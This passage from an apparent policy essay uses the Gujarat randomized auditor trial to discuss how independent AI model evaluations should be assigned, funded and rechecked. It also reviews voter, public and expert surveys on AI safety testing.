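Gujarat adopted much of the new system. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped to fund the research, reports that the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules as part of what the trial tested. It mentions random assignment and rechecks but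 not the accuracy bonus. The adoption shows that a government can run such a system at scale, but it does not replicate the trial because it has no comparison group, and J-PAL gives no figures for false reports since the change.

### What the trial implies for AI auditors

The White House accord leaves AI companies with an arrangement much like the one that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | White House accord |
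|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The accord creates no central fund |
| Rechecks | None in practice | 20 percent of readings | None reported |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year | None reported |

AI auditors will not necessarily write false reports. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November 2026, so an evaluator can report an unwelcome conclusion about a developer that selected it. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than the roughly 40 audit firms in the trial, and each has a more visible reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors may behave better in a market with few competitors, but they point out that recent American experience, including the failures of credit ratings before the financial crisis, shows that reputation is not enough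 without oversight.

Some features of the trial would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could randomly assign evaluators from an approved list. The draw would have to be limited to evaluators with the right skills, since a team that specialises in biological risks cannot take over a cybersecurity review.

Officials would need to recheck most reviews of AI models to create a risk similar to the one auditors faced in Gujarat. Each reading there had a 20 percent chance of being repeated by a college, so an auditor who filed ten false readings had an 89 percent chance that at least one would be repeated. At the same rate, an evaluator who softened its reports on two AI models in a year would face only a 36 percent chance of a recheck. UK AISI could recheck most reviews only if it had timely access to the models.

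A recheck must also be able to show that the original report was wrong. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, but AI testers still lack a standard method. Without one, an accuracy bonus might encourage evaluators to guess what the other team will say rather than look for unusual dangers, so rewarding agreement is probably the part of the package least suited to AI.

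### Voters and the price of disapproval

A president who overrides a reviewer might still worry about losing votes. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested whether Americans punish politicians who break democratic norms. They had about 1,700 people choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party.

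Candidates who supported undemocratic measures lost about 12 percent of their vote on average. In the contests that most resembled real elections, between candidates from different parties with different policies, they lost only 3.5 percent. Most respondents did not approve of the measures but cared more about other things, above all their own party winning.

The design is useful because it makes people give up something they want to punish a breach. Its weakness is that the candidates were imaginary, and real voters have to notice a breach before they can react to it. Voters would probably punish a president even less for bypassing a confidential model test than for ignoring a court. But views on AI testing do not yet follow party lines closely. Figures from Trump's movement asked him for mandatory testing in 2026, so a president could lose some supporters for bypassing a test, even if they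 would not switch to a party whose other policies they dislike.

Customers face a similar choice. Someone who thinks a developer should have waited for outside testers may keep using its model because the model writes better code. Researchers would miss this if they asked only whether developers should wait.

### What the public and experts say they want

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to carry out safety tests.

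British opinion looks similar. In a survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, almost nine in ten people said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This question comes closer to measuring support for a veto than Gallup's question about testing does, but it concerns stopping products already in use rather than approving them before release.

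These majorities are too large to dismiss as an effect of the wording, but the questions involved very little sacrifice. Gallup did mention that development would be slower, but few respondents could say what this would mean for them. Researchers would learn more by asking paying users whether they would accept a 13-day wait for a new model, as with GPT-5.6, or how much more they would pay for one that outsiders had tested. Records of subscriptions cancelled after a skipped review would be even better evidence.

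The surveys also predate the disputes of 2026. People who wanted independent testing in 2025 may have pictured scientists with published methods, not White House officials approving about 20 customers. Their support for testing therefore doesn't establish that they support how the administration handled GPT-5.6.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices for leading developers, and 51 replied. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models, and the same share supported assessing risks before deployment.

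The list also included notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model. The experts agreed with this on average, but it was not among the practices that nearly all of them supported. They may have doubted that governments were competent to use the information or would keep it secure. Notification gives a government only the chance to object, so the survey cannot show that experts wanted developers to wait for an answer.

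The survey's sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite, so the percentages do not represent everyone who works on AI. The replies are more useful as a record of what informed people considered normal in spring 2023, before the White House commitments. Some respondents worked at the companies that later made those commitments, but endorsing an audit in a questionnaire did not require them to delay a product.

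### From small stakes to billions

Most of the students in these experiments had little money at stake. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 for two hours. Bicchieri and colleagues paid only one student per session according to their choices and gave everyone else a flat $10. In the repeated game, a larger gain from skipping review makes compliance harder to sustain, and Keuschnigg and Wolbring found that the effects of disorder disappeared when more was at stake. Behaviour in small-stakes experiments is therefore a poor guide to how often a company would skip a review when a launch could bring in billions.

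Unlike the students, companies also keep records, employ lawyers and expect to deal with the same officials for years, which might help sustain a norm. Contributions were highest in groups of four players who stayed together, and such a group is a reasonable model of a market with a few leading developers. But the students had equal power to punish, while in the AI market a government can take a model off sale and a small rival can only complain.

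The Gujarat trial involved real businesses and real penalties, so its results should transfer better. The main difference is that its audits were compulsory. A plant that disliked its assigned auditor was still legally required to have one, whereas an American AI developer can leave a voluntary arrangement if it is randomly assigned a strict evaluator. The trial tested what happens when a client has power over its reviewer. Because the regulator wanted the reform and helped design it, the trial did not test what happens when the government itself wants a softer report, which is a concern some critics have about CAISSI.

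The same auditors reported differently under different terms. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because it depends more on the reviewer's incentives than on the client's size. The exact 80 percent reduction in false reports is much less likely to carry over.

Governments could test the idea directly by assigning evaluators at random to some AI models and letting developers choose evaluators for the rest. The small number of releases would make an effect hard to detect. If the rates of false reporting were the same as in Gujarat, ten models in each group would yield about three false reports where developers chose the evaluators and one or none where evaluators were assigned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need roughly 40 models in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.
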